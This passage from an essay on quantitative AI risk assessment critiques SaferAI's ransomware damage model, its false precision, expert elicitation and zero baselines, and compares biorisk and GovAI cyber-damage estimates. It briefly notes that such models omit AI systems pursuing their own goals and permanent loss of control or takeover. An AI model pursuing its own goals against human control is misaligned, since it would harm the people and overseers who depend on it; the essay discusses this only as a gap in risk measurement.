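The output has some of the false precision described above. For attackers with late-2025 AI, the ransomware results run from $8.8 million at the 5th percentile to $1.75 billion at the 95th, which the paper prints as 1748881431.3670. If the results roughly follow a lognormal curve, rerunning the 100,000 simulations with new seeds would typically move the 95th percentile by nearly $20 million. The table gives the most likely value, $103 million, but no mean, which on the same assumption would be about $450 million. The $103 million isn't comparable with the baseline's $102 million, because the first is the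 peak of a simulated distribution and the second is a product of most likely values, so the difference between them doesn't show that AI adds 1 percent. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

SaferAI has been fairly open about the rest of the documentation. The paper gives the types of distribution and plots the results for all nine scenarios. By May 2026, SaferAI had linked to the code for the simulated experts in its post *Quantitative AI risk assessment* and promised to release the nine complete models later. Each simulation run takes all its inputs from one expert, which preserves any general optimism or pessimism, but SaferAI acknowledges that the model otherwise treats inputs as independent. It had not yet tested the models against records of real incidents.

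A commenter on the post doubted that the steps were worthwhile and would have asked experts for the total damage instead. The commenter argued that experts can allow for attacks multiplying when they become profitable and defenders spending more when losses rise, while a fixed equation can't. The commenter added that if experts agree on every step but not on the total, they have a disagreement that the organisers' equation doesn't show. SaferAI replied that experts asked for a total may be picturing different scenarios, and that it hopes to try both methods. It is sensible to ask for both the steps and the total, as in part 4 of the file, because a large gap between the calculated total and the experts' direct estimate would show that either the steps or the equation had left something out.

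Deaths can also serve as a countable endpoint. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people. The experts' median estimate was 0.3 percent, or 1.5 percent if language models gained several abilities, such as matching a top team of virologists at troubleshooting. The probability and the loss describe the same event, and if the death toll is exactly 100,000, expected deaths rise from 300 to 1,500 a year. The probabilities are still elicited from experts, but health agencies could count the deaths.

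### What a smaller endpoint leaves out

At $102 million a year, the ransomware scenario would take about 9,800 years to cause the trillion dollars of damage in Carlsmith's fourth premise. At $2.9 billion a year, the 95th percentile for an AI system that solves every task in both benchmarks, it would still take more than three centuries. An analyst can't estimate the risk of catastrophe by extending the curve, because the attackers in this model are people who want money. The model has no row for AI systems that pursue their own goals or for permanent loss of control.

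The method also needs a baseline above zero. If experts estimate that AI would double the number of ransomware groups, the result is still zero if there are none to begin with. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this problem for attacks that don't yet happen, and say that entirely new kinds of attack need a different approach. An AI takeover also has a baseline of zero. The methodology paper lists loss of control among the risks the method is meant to cover, but SaferAI said in the comments on its post that it was pursuing a more qualitative approach for that risk.

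Choosing a middle-sized endpoint recovers some of what is lost. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* models AI helping people build data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. It identifies the main bottleneck as the rare exploits that let a worm spread through widely used software without anyone clicking on anything. Such a worm could do far more damage than one ransomware group, and analysts can still compare it with past cases.

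A measurable endpoint can miss ordinary harm too. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs* points out that companies' safety frameworks usually look for single large events, while cybercrime causes damage through many small ones. An estimate of the chance of a billion-dollar attack would leave out a million $1,000 thefts, which cost the same in total. Money is also a poor measure of a hospital closure or a death, but SaferAI used dollars for everything to keep its scenarios comparable.

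A regulator worried about catastrophe should therefore ask for the narrow estimate in addition to the catastrophe estimate, not as a substitute for it. The narrow estimate is useful because it can be checked against incident records within a year or two. If the model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and the records show no change, the analyst has to explain why. An analyst who has done this a few times may build a better model of catastrophe, although the skill may not carry over.
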